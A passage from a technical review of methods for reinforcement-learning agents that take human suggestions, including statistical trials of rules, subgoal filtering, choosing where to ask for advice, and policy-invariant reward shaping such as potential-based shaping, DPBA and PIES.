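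The paper's pseudocode instead uses the result for rule 1 alone to decide about both rules, so it defies both or neither. If the ghost rule is rule 1, the program marks both for defiance, including the helpful one. If the quadrant rule is rule 1, it probably keeps both, including the harmful one. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the order of the rules should not matter and the text describes one rule to defy and one to obey. Basing the condition for rule 1 on the agents with rule 2 alone corrects it.

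Even the corrected version handles irrelevant rules badly. Suppose the ghost rule helps and the other rule makes no difference. The test of the irrelevant rule should stay non-significant, so the algorithm keeps lengthening the runs. If it reaches the maximum, it defies both rules, despite clear evidence all along that the ghost rule helps. Judging each rule separately would avoid this.

### False alarms, early verdicts and cost

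Repeated testing makes it likely that an irrelevant rule will eventually produce a significant result by chance. Medical statisticians know the problem well from trials in which doctors check the results as patients accumulate. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, published in 1978, gives the probability of at least one false alarm when two treatments are equally good and each test uses the usual 5% level:

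| Number of tests | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A false alarm is certain if the number of tests is unlimited, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* also points out. The figures in the table apply when each test adds new data to the old. The algorithm appears to create new agents whenever it lengthens the runs, which makes the tests independent and false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

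Requiring both tests to be significant at once makes two irrelevant rules less likely to pass by chance. It gives little protection when one rule has an obvious effect, because the first false alarm about the other rule then satisfies the requirement. This is harmless if the other rule is irrelevant, but harmful if its effect would show up only later, because the algorithm then judges the rule on a chance result before the real effect appears.

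Early results can also be correct and still mislead. The top-row rule raises the average score in the grid world until about episode 490 and lowers it from then on. A test that ends before then will keep the rule, and using more agents per group would only increase the statistical confidence in that decision. The Pac-Man comparison gave a significant result after just one episode, but only the long runs could show that the result held up.

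*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) limits the false alarms. It trains each agent a few times, perhaps five, and compares the scores. If the difference isn't clear, it trains each agent five more times and tests all the scores together, repeating this up to a preset number of rounds. To judge a difference, it shuffles the scores between the agents many times and counts how often the shuffled scores show a gap as large. It divides the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm among the rounds, so with five rounds each may add only 1%. It also allows for comparisons among several agents.

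When the result is unclear, this procedure adds more training runs of the same length, whereas the Pac-Man algorithm makes the runs longer. The experimenter still has to choose a length that gives late effects time to appear. Mathieu and colleagues also warn that their test can go wrong with too few runs per round, and they advise planning for at least 30 runs per agent in total. Of 18 papers from a major 2022 conference that tested agents on a popular set of simulated robots, 11 used only three to five runs.

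Trial runs also use training episodes, which the suggestion was supposed to save. With 30 agents per group and new agents each time, reaching d = 10 takes 4,950 episodes, about half of a full Pac-Man training run. With 200 agents per group, it takes 33,000, more than three full runs. The paper does not specify the minimum number of agents that the algorithm needs. The trials can be worthwhile if the episodes are fast simulations or if many later agents will use the same rules. For a single robot learning a single task, it would often be quicker to ignore the advice.

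Testing more rules requires more groups. One way to extend the algorithm is to compare a group that has every rule with groups that each lack one, which takes 11 groups for ten rules. But this can miss the value of rules that do the same job. If two rules both keep the agent out of the lava, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing every combination of ten rules would take 1,024 groups.

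A program can reduce the training it needs by dropping poor candidates early. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this for shaping rewards. The algorithm starts one policy for each candidate reward, then repeatedly picks a candidate, trains its policy a little further and measures the task reward. Promising candidates get more training, but the others still get some in case they improve late. On simulated robots, ORSO found rewards about as good as those designed by experts, using as little as an eighth of the computing needed to train every candidate fully. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) applies the same approach to choosing among agents during training.

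The method works only as well as early results predict later ones. The theoretical guarantee in *ORSO* assumes that one candidate has the highest total reward at every point in training. The top-row rule violates this assumption because it leads for 490 episodes and then falls behind permanently.

### Trials of written skills

Since 2025, researchers have run many with-and-without tests on language-model agents. A skill for such an agent is a set of written instructions that it reads before or during a task, so testing one doesn't require retraining the agent. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without human-curated skills on 87 tasks. Averaged over 18 combinations of model and software, the skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Skill packages with at most three modules did better than larger ones.

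These are carefully prepared skills for tasks that need expertise, so the result shows what good suggestions can do but is only weak evidence about suggestions from non-experts. The test also gives the agent the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made the same benchmark more realistic by adding distracting skills or making agents search a large collection of skills, and success rates fell as conditions became more realistic.

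A skill chosen because it does well in trials may not help on other tasks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) examines programs that rewrite a skill and keep versions that do well on a set of development tasks. Across sixteen rewritten skills, success on separate test tasks was only 0.1 percentage points higher than with the original skill. For nine of them, it was 1.4 points lower on average, even though the programs had recorded gains on the development tasks. The rewritten skills also gave the agents about 16% more text to process.

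When someone tests many suggestions and keeps the highest scorer, some of its advantage is likely to be luck or a good fit to the trial tasks. The same is true of human rules for Pac-Man. Finding out how good the chosen suggestion is requires testing it again on fresh runs, preferably on boards that weren't used to choose it.

### Learning which subgoals to keep

HAI-GO judges subgoals while the agent learns, so it doesn't need separate trials. *Human-AI Collaborative Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and Leong, 2023) presents it for agents with two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal, such as a doorway, and the lower level spends the next few steps trying to reach it. An earlier paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), used expert-written subgoals as a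 fixed sequence. HAI-GO instead starts from a list of candidates and can drop the ones that don't help.

For each candidate, the program learns a probability q of keeping it. It adjusts q to minimise

L = E[½(y − Q)²] + KL(q ‖ δ)

Here Q is the upper level's current estimate of how much reward will follow from the subgoal it has chosen. The target y is a newer estimate, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next subgoal among those the program has kept. E is the average over keeping and dropping the candidate, weighted by q. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior δ, the probability of keeping the candidate that the designer chose beforehand.

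Suppose the average error is K when the program keeps a candidate and D when it drops it. Holding these errors fixed, the value of q that minimises the loss satisfies

q / (1 − q) = δ / (1 − δ) × e^(D − K)

If removing a candidate raises the error by 1, the candidate ends up with q = 0.73 under an even prior of 0.5, but only 0.23 under a sceptical prior of 0.1.

Under this formula, whether a useless candidate is kept depends on the prior. If the agent relies on a doorway, dropping it lowers the target y, which leaves the old estimate Q too high and increases the error. But dropping a corner of the room that the agent has no use for changes neither the target nor the error, so q stays at the prior δ. After training, HAI-GO keeps a candidate only if the probability of keeping it exceeds the probability of dropping it by more than a threshold φ. With an even prior, the difference is zero and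 the corner is dropped, while a prior of 0.9 gives a difference of 0.8, so the corner is kept unless φ is at least 0.8.

This loss measures how well the agent predicts reward, which is only indirectly related to how much reward it gets. The loss also depends on the scale of the rewards. If all values lie between 0 and 1 and the program averages the error over steps, D and K can differ by at most 0.5. A prior of 0.5 can then rise to at most 0.62, however useful the subgoal is. Someone who chooses δ and φ without looking at the rewards could easily keep everything or nothing.

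During training, the upper level chooses from the filtered list with a probability that gradually increases, and otherwise from the full list. Using the full list gives poorly rated candidates another chance. *HERAKLES* (2025), which filters subgoals by whether the agent can currently reach them, also occasionally allows subgoals that fail the filter, because an agent that never practised them would not get better at reaching them.

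Ma and colleagues tested HAI-GO in mazes, once with candidate subgoals spread through the rooms and once with misleading ones that could send the agent on useless detours. In both tests, it converged faster than two earlier methods and gave useful candidates more weight the closer they were to the exit. However, the researchers wrote all the candidates themselves, including the misleading ones, and assumed that the list contained a workable way to divide the task. They did not report how many runs they averaged to produce their learning curves. The experiment shows that HAI-GO can discard some deliberately planted mistakes, but these may be easier to spot than the ones real non-experts make.

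The successor, HUBS-GO, also learns how subgoals relate to each other. If there are two keys and two matching doors, the agent needs only one key and its door, but a program that judges each subgoal separately may keep all four. *Mixed-Initiative Bayesian Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and Leong, 2024) reports the following average rewards per episode over training, where the maximum is 1 and h-DQN is an older method that does not filter its subgoals.

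| Agent | Four rooms | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|
| HUBS-GO, researchers' subgoals | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HUBS-GO, incorrect subgoals added | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| HUBS-GO without links between subgoals | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| h-DQN, researchers' subgoals | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| h-DQN, incorrect subgoals added | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| HIRO, which finds its own subgoals | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Filtering reduced the damage from incorrect subgoals but did not remove it. With good subgoals, HUBS-GO beat HIRO, which needs no human subgoals. With incorrect ones added, it did worse than HIRO in both mazes. The version without links, which judges each subgoal separately as HAI-GO does, did worse than HIRO even with good subgoals. So a designer who doubts the quality of the suggestions might do better to let the agent find its own subgoals. However, these comparisons use averages over all of training, and the agents with incorrect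 subgoals improved quickly after the early confusion.

A sensible subgoal can also fail to help. In *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), an AI model chose intermediate goals from a given list, and the agent received a reward for reaching them, but this brought no gain. According to the paper, a subgoal must be useful for the task, and reaching it must give the agent a signal it can learn from at its current level of ability. For example, a doorway that the agent never reaches provides no signal, so a filter that judges subgoals by their results will reject it, even though it might have been useful a few thousand episodes later.

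### When it is safe to forbid actions

A program can sometimes use a person's knowledge to rule out actions without testing it first, and still be guaranteed to keep the best action. The guarantee given by Abel and colleagues requires the person's estimate of the Q-value of every action in every state, with no estimate off by more than a known amount β. The program then forbids an action only if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state.

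The best action always survives. At worst, the person underestimates it by β and overestimates some other action by β. Since the other action is really no better, its estimate can be at most 2β higher. By the same reasoning, any action that survives has a true value at most 4β below that of the best one.

In the grid world, this works well for the lava but poorly for detours. Stepping into the lava at the start is about 200 points worse than going up, so the program is sure to forbid it if every estimate is within 50 points of the truth, which takes very little expertise. Going up again from the cell above the start loses only 0.11 points, so the program is sure to forbid that move only if every estimate is within 0.03 points of the truth.

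The condition is hard to meet because it covers every state. In the earlier example, a person mistakes the lava cell next to the start for floor. That one estimate is wrong by about 200 points, so β must be at least 200. The program then forbids only actions that look more than 400 points worse than the best, and no action looks that bad. If the designer doesn't know about the mistake and sets β at 0.03, the guarantee no longer holds, and the program may forbid the safe move and allow the fatal one. A rule such as "don't leave the quadrant" comes with no estimates, so nobody can check it against the condition.

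The paper also claims too much when it says that the agent's whole policy will be at most 4β worse than the best one. The proof covers only a single poor action followed by optimal ones, and small losses can add up. Bumping into the left-hand wall once at the start loses 0.05, because it delays the goal by one step. With β at 0.014, the limit is 0.056, so the program may leave this move available. An agent that bumps into the wall forever loses the full 0.53, almost ten times the limit. This error does not affect the guarantee that the best action survives.

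Abel and colleagues tested blocking an agent's actions, using programs in place of people. In a simple ball-catching game, they added a large penalty for moving too fast, and a program blocked every move that would break the speed limit. Over 400,000 actions, an agent without this protection had a total reward about five times worse than the protected agent's, although it was performing nearly as well by the end. In a taxi game, a program stopped the agent from dropping passengers off in the wrong place, which sped up learning. Both rules were correct by design, so the experiments don't measure how often people would forbid the wrong thing.

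A softer rule can be corrected but never fully prevents the mistake. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent that learns from experience which actions people don't reward. If people never reward an action, the probability that the agent takes it after n experiences is α / (α + β + n), where α and β (unrelated to the β above) describe its initial tendencies to take the action and to avoid it. With both set to 1, the probability is still 1% after 98 experiences. A 1% chance of breaking the quadrant rule is harmless and may be useful, but a 1% chance of stepping into the lava loses the agent 2 points on average, twice what it gets for reaching the goal.

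## Choosing where to ask for a suggestion

An agent can pick a state and ask for a suggestion there instead of waiting for people to volunteer one. The choice of state affects how much the suggestion helps. Suppose the grid-world agent may ask for one new action, and the person suggests a diagonal step. In the starting square, a step up and to the right shortens the route from seven moves to six and raises the return from 0.53 to 0.59. In the top-left corner, a step down and to the right also saves a move, but an agent that has learned the shortest route never visits that corner, so the suggestion doesn't raise its return.

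A poor suggestion also does more harm in some states than in others. The agent must try a new action to find out that it is bad, so adding "jump two cells right" at the start gives it another way into the lava. The states where a good suggestion would help the agent most are often those where it will encounter a bad one most often.

### Scoring the room for improvement

Mandel and colleagues designed Expected Local Improvement (ELI) for agents that ask people to add actions. Each state begins with at least one action. From time to time, the agent scores every state and requests a new action for the one with the highest score.

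Let A be the actions the agent already has in state s, and let p(x) be the probability density with which the person would suggest a new action x. V(s | A) is the best return the agent can get from s with its present actions, and V(s | A, x) is the best return once x is available. The expected gain from asking is

ELI(s) = ∫ [V(s | A, x) − V(s | A)] p(x) dx

A suggestion no better than the existing actions adds zero, because the agent can ignore it once it knows this. The integral therefore needs to cover only the suggestions that bring an improvement. Nobody knows how large the improvement would be, so ELI assumes that every such suggestion reaches Vmax, the highest value any action could have in that state. The bracket is then a constant, and what remains of the integral is the probability of an improvement:

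ELI(s) ≤ (Vmax − V(s | A)) × P(x improves on A)

To estimate this probability, ELI begins with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each of the n existing actions then counts as a failure, since none of them beats the best one. This gives Beta(1, n + 1), whose mean is 1/(n + 2). With V̂ as the estimate of V(s | A), the final score is

score(s) = (Vmax − V̂) / (n + 2)

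The Beta step is slightly pessimistic. If a person's suggestions are independent draws from one continuous distribution, then after n suggestions the chance that the next is the best so far is exactly 1/(n + 1). The Beta step's estimate gets closer to this value as n grows.

ELI uses optimism twice, with opposite effects on the score. Vmax overestimates what a new action would bring, which raises the score and keeps the agent from giving up on a state too early. V̂, the highest of ten sampled values that fit the data, overestimates existing actions that the agent has rarely tried, which lowers the score. The agent can reduce its uncertainty about existing actions by trying them, but only another request can reveal what else a person might suggest.

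For example, state A has one action, V̂ = 4 and Vmax = 10, while state B has four actions, V̂ = 1 and the same Vmax. State A scores 6/3 = 2 and state B scores 9/6 = 1.5. B has more room for improvement, but none of its four actions has produced a value above 1. The table shows the next requests if no new action helps in either state.

| Request | Score of A | Score of B | Where the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
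| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | A |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | A (a tie, so either would do) |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.50 | B |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.29 | B |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.13 | A |

A success lowers the score much faster. If the third request produces an action that raises V̂ in state B to 7, B's score falls to 3/7, or 0.43, and the agent goes back to A. A success therefore leads the agent to ask elsewhere, whereas an ordinary trial-and-error learner returns to whatever has just succeeded. The scores in the table also assume that the agent has tried each new action. Until it has, the untried action keeps V̂ high, which makes another request in the same state less likely.

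The score is "local" because it counts the gain in the state itself. Maximising the gain for the whole task would give the agent no reason to request an action that only leads somewhere promising. ELI instead improves states near the reward first, then the states that lead to them. The drawback is that the formula doesn't measure how often the agent visits a state, so ELI relies on V̂ to keep it away from remote states, since V̂ should stay high where the agent has little experience.

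### Simulated proposers and two real teachers

In the 2017 experiments, a program rather than a person added an action every 20 episodes. The tasks were a six-state chain, a 36-state maze, and a task with 13 states and over a million possible actions. Averaged over 1,000 runs, ELI clearly beat random choice among the visited states in all three. Choosing states in proportion to how often the agent visited them did worse than random choice in the chain, where the most visited states had no room for improvement, but better in the million-action task, where most states still did.

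Each action in that last task is a string of 20 bits. The reward is the number of bits that match the state's hidden best string, minus 10. One simulated proposer improved with practice. Each of its suggestions was equally likely to match or beat the quality of its best so far in that state. ELI still did well, although its formula assumes that people don't improve.

Another proposer was more likely to suggest actions with more wrong bits. Its suggestions lowered the score of an agent that chose at random, but a learning agent performed very well with them, especially under ELI. The learning agent needed only an occasional good action and could drop the rest. However, the proposer was barely worse than guessing. Its definition in *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, 2017), a doctoral thesis, implies that its suggestions matched 9.5 bits on average, compared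 with 10 for a random string. A person with a firm false belief could make much worse suggestions.

The thesis also reports a preliminary trial with real people. Two educators wrote hints for Riddle Books, an online game about math word problems. One had taught high school for six years and the other had a doctorate in mathematics education, so if they were non-experts, it was only in machine learning. One group of players got only the game's original hints. For a second group, the educators also wrote hints for situations ELI had chosen, and for a third they wrote hints for situations chosen at random. They wrote 15 hints for each of these two groups, without knowing which group a hint was for.

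The new hints made up 34% of all hints shown in the ELI group but only 4% in the random group, which suggests that most of the randomly chosen requests wasted the educators' time. It is less clear whether the new hints helped players. The ELI group's negative reward was 29% smaller than that of the group with only the original hints, but each group gained only about 15 relevant players per weekday. The random group also did better than the group with only the original hints, even though its players rarely saw a new one, so some of these differences are probably noise.

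Earlier versions of the system chose badly where to ask. The first kept asking about the same group of situations. The second started well but then asked about situations that few players reached, because its supposedly optimistic estimates were too low, and any score that doesn't count visits has this weakness.

### Asking about uncertain moves

Other methods ask for verdicts on actions the agent has already taken, and they usually ask where the agent is uncertain. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines this approach with policy shaping and also estimates each teacher's reliability. After an episode, for each move the agent made, the program estimates the probability p that it was the best one available. The estimate combines earlier verdicts with the Q-values, which the program treats as more certain the more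 often the agent has tried a move.

The program then requests verdicts on the moves with the highest uncertainty. With N actions to choose from, it computes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

H = −p′ log₂ p′ − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p′)

With four actions and no information, p is 0.25, p′ is 0.5 and H reaches its maximum of 1. The usual entropy of a yes/no question would instead peak at p = 0.5, when the agent already clearly favours one action.

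Four simulated teachers, with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, judged the moves in the grid games. Each result is the average of 50 runs of 1,000 episodes. The agent also learned to dose insulin for three simulated diabetes patients, with five teachers and five runs of 2,000 episodes. The table gives the area under the learning curve for the games and, for one patient, the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the target range.

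| Task | No verdicts | Verdicts on random moves | Verdicts on uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, several routes | 0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, hardest maze | 0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Insulin dosing, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |

Asking about uncertain moves did best in every test, but verdicts on random moves achieved between 71% and 99% of the total gain across the six games and three patients. Choosing the moves mattered most where the agent had to pass through narrow gaps or avoid a ghost. Erskine and colleagues suggest that in open tasks the agent is often uncertain because several actions are equally good, so the answer makes little difference. They also suspect that in Taxi the agent's uncertainty early in training reflected only a lack of experience.

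### A rule in advance or advice on request

A person can also write down advice before training starts and then leave. This is convenient, but the person has to guess what the agent will find difficult. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* describes how the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" went wrong in the threat-free version of Kangaroo. The researchers raised the Q-value of going up so that the agent would favour it on ladders, but the agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again and exploit the inflated value. The rule is sensible when the kangaroo is on its way up, so the problem was partly how the program used it.

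The paper's alternative is to request advice during training. After each round, the agent plays test episodes and computes the entropy of its policy in every state it visits:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A state's entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action there and highest if all actions are equally likely. An expert recommends an action for the state with the highest entropy, and may also name the features that make that action right. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, "move up when oxygen is low" applies whatever else is on the screen. The agent could ask the expert three times in Kangaroo and five times in Seaquest.

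To measure the results, the researchers had the language model GPT-5 write rules for good play and counted how many the trained agent followed. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Advice | Kangaroo, no threats | Kangaroo with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Rule in advance | 100% | 25% | – |
| Rule in advance and shaping reward | 67% | 25% | – |
| On request, action only | – | 75% | 44% |
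| On request, action and features | – | 100% | 75% |

Naming the features also raised the average return after 300,000 training steps, from 40 to 110 in Seaquest and from 51 to 55 in Kangaroo. So a general rule can be useful if it specifies the right conditions.

The case against advice in advance is weaker than the table suggests. The ladder rule did its damage without threats present, and nobody tested advice on request in that setting. The advance rule alone still scored 100% there, so this measure missed the damage that the paper describes. The drop to 67% is a difference of one rule out of three. With the monkey present, the two kinds of advice probably also differed in content, because an expert who sees where the agent is stuck can address that situation. The researchers did not give the requested advice in advance or make the same number of requests in random states, so the experiment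 can't separate the effects of timing, content and place.

Requesting advice does not protect against the ladder problem either. The program that handles requested advice also raises the Q-value of the recommended action above the others. The agent follows the advice only with some probability, which can fall during training, but the inflated Q-value could still lead it into a loop.

### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

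Mandel and colleagues say that asking where the agent is uncertain "does not make sense" in their setting, yet it helped in the crowd experiments. The two positions are compatible because Mandel and colleagues ask for new actions, while the crowd experiments ask for advice about existing ones. If the agent hasn't yet compared its four moves in a cell, the advice "go right" can reduce its uncertainty without it having to try the others. Adding a diagonal step increases the uncertainty, because the agent then has a fifth move to try.

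Even for advice about existing actions, uncertainty is only a rough guide to where an agent should ask. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, point out that an agent in an unfamiliar state needs no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action. In a familiar state, however, a small change in the estimates may change the decision.

*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) tested the two criteria against each other in a grid of 441 cells. The agent was told how its moves worked but not which places its operator wanted it to reach or avoid. It could ask five times what the operator would do in a particular cell, and a program answered. One version of the agent chose the cell where the answer would raise the expected return most, and another chose the cell where the operator's choice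 was most uncertain.

Choosing where to ask by expected return gave a better first question than choosing by uncertainty at all four discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.2, where only the next few steps matter, choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, because many of the answers were about distant cells. At 0.99, uncertainty did better on the fourth and fifth questions, which can happen because choosing the best single question each time doesn't guarantee the best set of five.

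The agent of Shihab and colleagues also estimates how useful an answer would be before asking a small language model for one. In a simple navigation task, it earned an average of 0.122 with 75 requests over 60 episodes. An agent that never asked earned 0.093, one that asked when uncertain earned 0.087 with 557 requests, and one that always asked earned 0.056. The comparison puts the agent that asked when uncertain at a disadvantage, because its threshold was so low that nearly every state counted as uncertain. In a second task, the agent that never asked did best.

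The researchers then gave every method the same number of requests. Across two tasks and two advisers, using estimated value to choose when to ask beat asking at random in only one of four comparisons. It never clearly beat a fixed schedule that used up the requests early. The agent's advantage therefore came mainly from asking rarely, which makes sense with an adviser whose answers did more harm than good when the agent always asked. More advice can help when the advice is better. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, a person allowed to advise on 10% of the states helped significantly more than one limited to 5%, as long as the advice had low uncertainty.

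An agent can also decide when to ask by watching its own progress. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) let a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its learning stalled or got worse. The arm learned to pick up a cube every time, compared with 61% of the time without help, and used 13.2% of its request budget. Asking at random was just as successful and used 12.6%. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help was about equally useful at many moments.

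## Using suggestions so that wrong ones cannot change the final policy

Testing suggestions and asking for them in the right places both reduce the number of bad ones, but some still get through. Another approach is to accept every suggestion but limit how long it can affect the agent. The aim is policy invariance, which means that the added guidance, however bad, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

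A bicycle simulation from 1998 shows what can happen without it. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm wanted an agent to learn to ride to a goal, so they added a shaping reward for riding towards it, but they did not penalise riding away. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agent rode in a loop, collecting the shaping reward again and again. The grid-world agent had the same problem, since it earned more by stepping right and left forever than by reaching the goal.

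Giving each bonus only once prevents such loops, but it can still change which route is best. Suppose the agent gets a single bonus of +1 for reaching the top-left corner. The detour through that corner then returns 1.16 (0.81 for the bonus and 0.35 for the goal), against 0.53 for the shortest route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about shaping rewards from language models and adds that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes.

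### Rewards that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping reward that cannot change the optimal policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, an agent that walks once around a loop of four neighbouring cells with potentials 2, 7, 3 and 5 earns shaping rewards of +5, −4, +2 and −3, which add up to zero. The total would be zero for any potentials, because each one is added once and subtracted once.

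With discounting, the terms in the middle still cancel. Over T moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so the shaping rewards add the same amount to every policy's return. In the agent's table, the optimal Q-value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

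*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a loop can earn shaping reward. Suppose each state's potential in the grid world is minus the number of moves to the goal, so the start has −7. With γ = 0.9, an agent that bumps into the wall at the start gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−7) + 7 = 0.7 each time, for a discounted total of 7 if it does this forever. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects 7 in discounted shaping rewards, plus 0.53 for reaching the goal, so bumping into the wall is still worse.

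The cancellation can also fail when an episode ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. Suppose someone mistakes the lava cell next to the start for treasure and gives it a potential of 300. An agent that steps into the lava ends the episode and loses 200 points, but it gains 270 from the new potential, so it learns to step in. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, whatever value people suggest, so that the mistake has no effect.

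In 2003, Eric Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on the behaviour of a tabular Q-learning agent as starting every Q-value in state s at Φ(s) instead of zero, provided that the agent's choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. All four actions in the starting square then begin with a value of −7. With α = 0.5, one step up changes the value of that action to −6.2, one bump into the wall changes the value of its action to −6.65, and one fall into the lava changes the value of its action to −103.5. After trying each action once, the agent prefers "up", although it has never reached the goal. Without shaping, it had to walk the whole route seven times before the value of that move rose above zero.

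A potential is therefore a first guess at the value of each state. Experience can overwrite a wrong guess, so it does no permanent harm, but overwriting it can take a long time.

### The attempt to accept any advice

Few people could write down a potential, because they would have to score every state on a single scale, whereas advice like "go right" is about an action. A program can't always derive a potential from simpler feedback either. For example, if each step right earns +1 and each step left earns 0, going right and then back left earns a total of +1. With γ = 1, the rewards from a potential always sum to zero over a loop, so no potential can reproduce this feedback.

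Two extensions seemed to offer a way round the problem. Potentials can depend on the action as well as the state, and they can change during training. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined the two in dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which they designed to accept any reward a person might give. The program takes the person's feedback f(s, a), reverses its sign and learns the long-run value of the result:

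Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [−f(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

β is a learning rate and a′ is the agent's next action. On top of the task reward, the agent receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), with both potentials as they stand when the agent takes the respective actions. The reversed sign makes this work. Once Φ has stopped changing, the term in brackets is zero, which means that γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals f(s, a). The agent ends up receiving the person's feedback as an ordinary extra reward.

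That result should raise suspicion, since an ordinary extra reward misled the bicycle agent. The 2015 paper contained a proof that the optimal policy would not change as long as every potential started at zero, but Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found an error in it.

When potentials depend on actions, so does the term left over after the cancellation, and the agent must correct for it before comparing actions. The sum starts when the agent chooses an action, so the leftover term at step t is −Φₜ(s, a), and the agent should choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). The proof instead used the initial potential Φ₀, which is correct only for the first action of training. Because Φ₀ was zero everywhere, the correction appeared unnecessary.

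The original experiments used good advice, so they could not have exposed the mistake. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a grid of only four cells, where a program rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. The DPBA agent never learned the best route, even with much more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed this.

But the correction also removed the benefit. When the program rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Positive feedback makes Φ increasingly negative early in training. The agent has collected its shaping rewards under earlier, less negative values of Φ, but it adds the latest, more negative values when it compares actions. This discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

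### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues replaced DPBA with policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which never touches the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone. Separately, it learns Φ from the advice, using the same update as before. The two meet only when the agent picks an action, which is the one that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Because Φ adds up the negative of the feedback, subtracting it favours the actions the adviser liked. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no direct influence after C episodes. Although the advice influenced the agent's earlier experience, the agent will then find the optimal policy under the same conditions as an ordinary learner, including enough exploration and enough remaining training time.

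The agent escapes serious mistakes much faster than mild ones. Suppose someone recommends "right" in the starting square. After one fall into the lava, the Q-value of "right" is −100, and advice worth a point or two can't outweigh that. In the cell above the start, however, going up instead of right loses only 0.11. If the advice makes "up" look better by 1 point, even an agent with perfect Q-values will go up until ξ falls below 0.11. With C = 100, that takes 90 episodes.

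In the four-cell grid, the PIES agent found the best route despite the bad advice, and good advice sped it up slightly. The larger tests used only good advice. One was a 400-cell grid in which the adviser rewarded moves right or down, towards the goal. The other was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The adviser rewarded pushes towards the side on which the pole was leaning. In both tests, PIES learned faster than an agent without advice. So the evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice comes only from the four-cell grid, and all the advice came from programs.

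The researchers also chose C to suit the advice. After trying several values in the four-cell grid, they used 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. Someone with a new adviser doesn't know which value to pick. With a single weight, good suggestions also lose influence along with the bad ones. A separate trust value for each suggestion could keep the good ones.

### Letting the returns set the weight

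*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule by letting the agent choose, at the start of each episode, whether to follow the values it has learned from the advice or those it has learned from the task reward. At the end of the episode, the agent records the return. This is a two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a player must find the better of two machines without wasting too many coins on the worse one.

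Standard bandit methods assume that each machine's average payout stays the same. Here the payouts change because the agent is learning. Advice that leads quickly to a mediocre result looks best at first, so a method that usually picks the higher past average will rarely try the task policy, which then has little chance to improve. Satsangi and Behboudian propose three alternatives:

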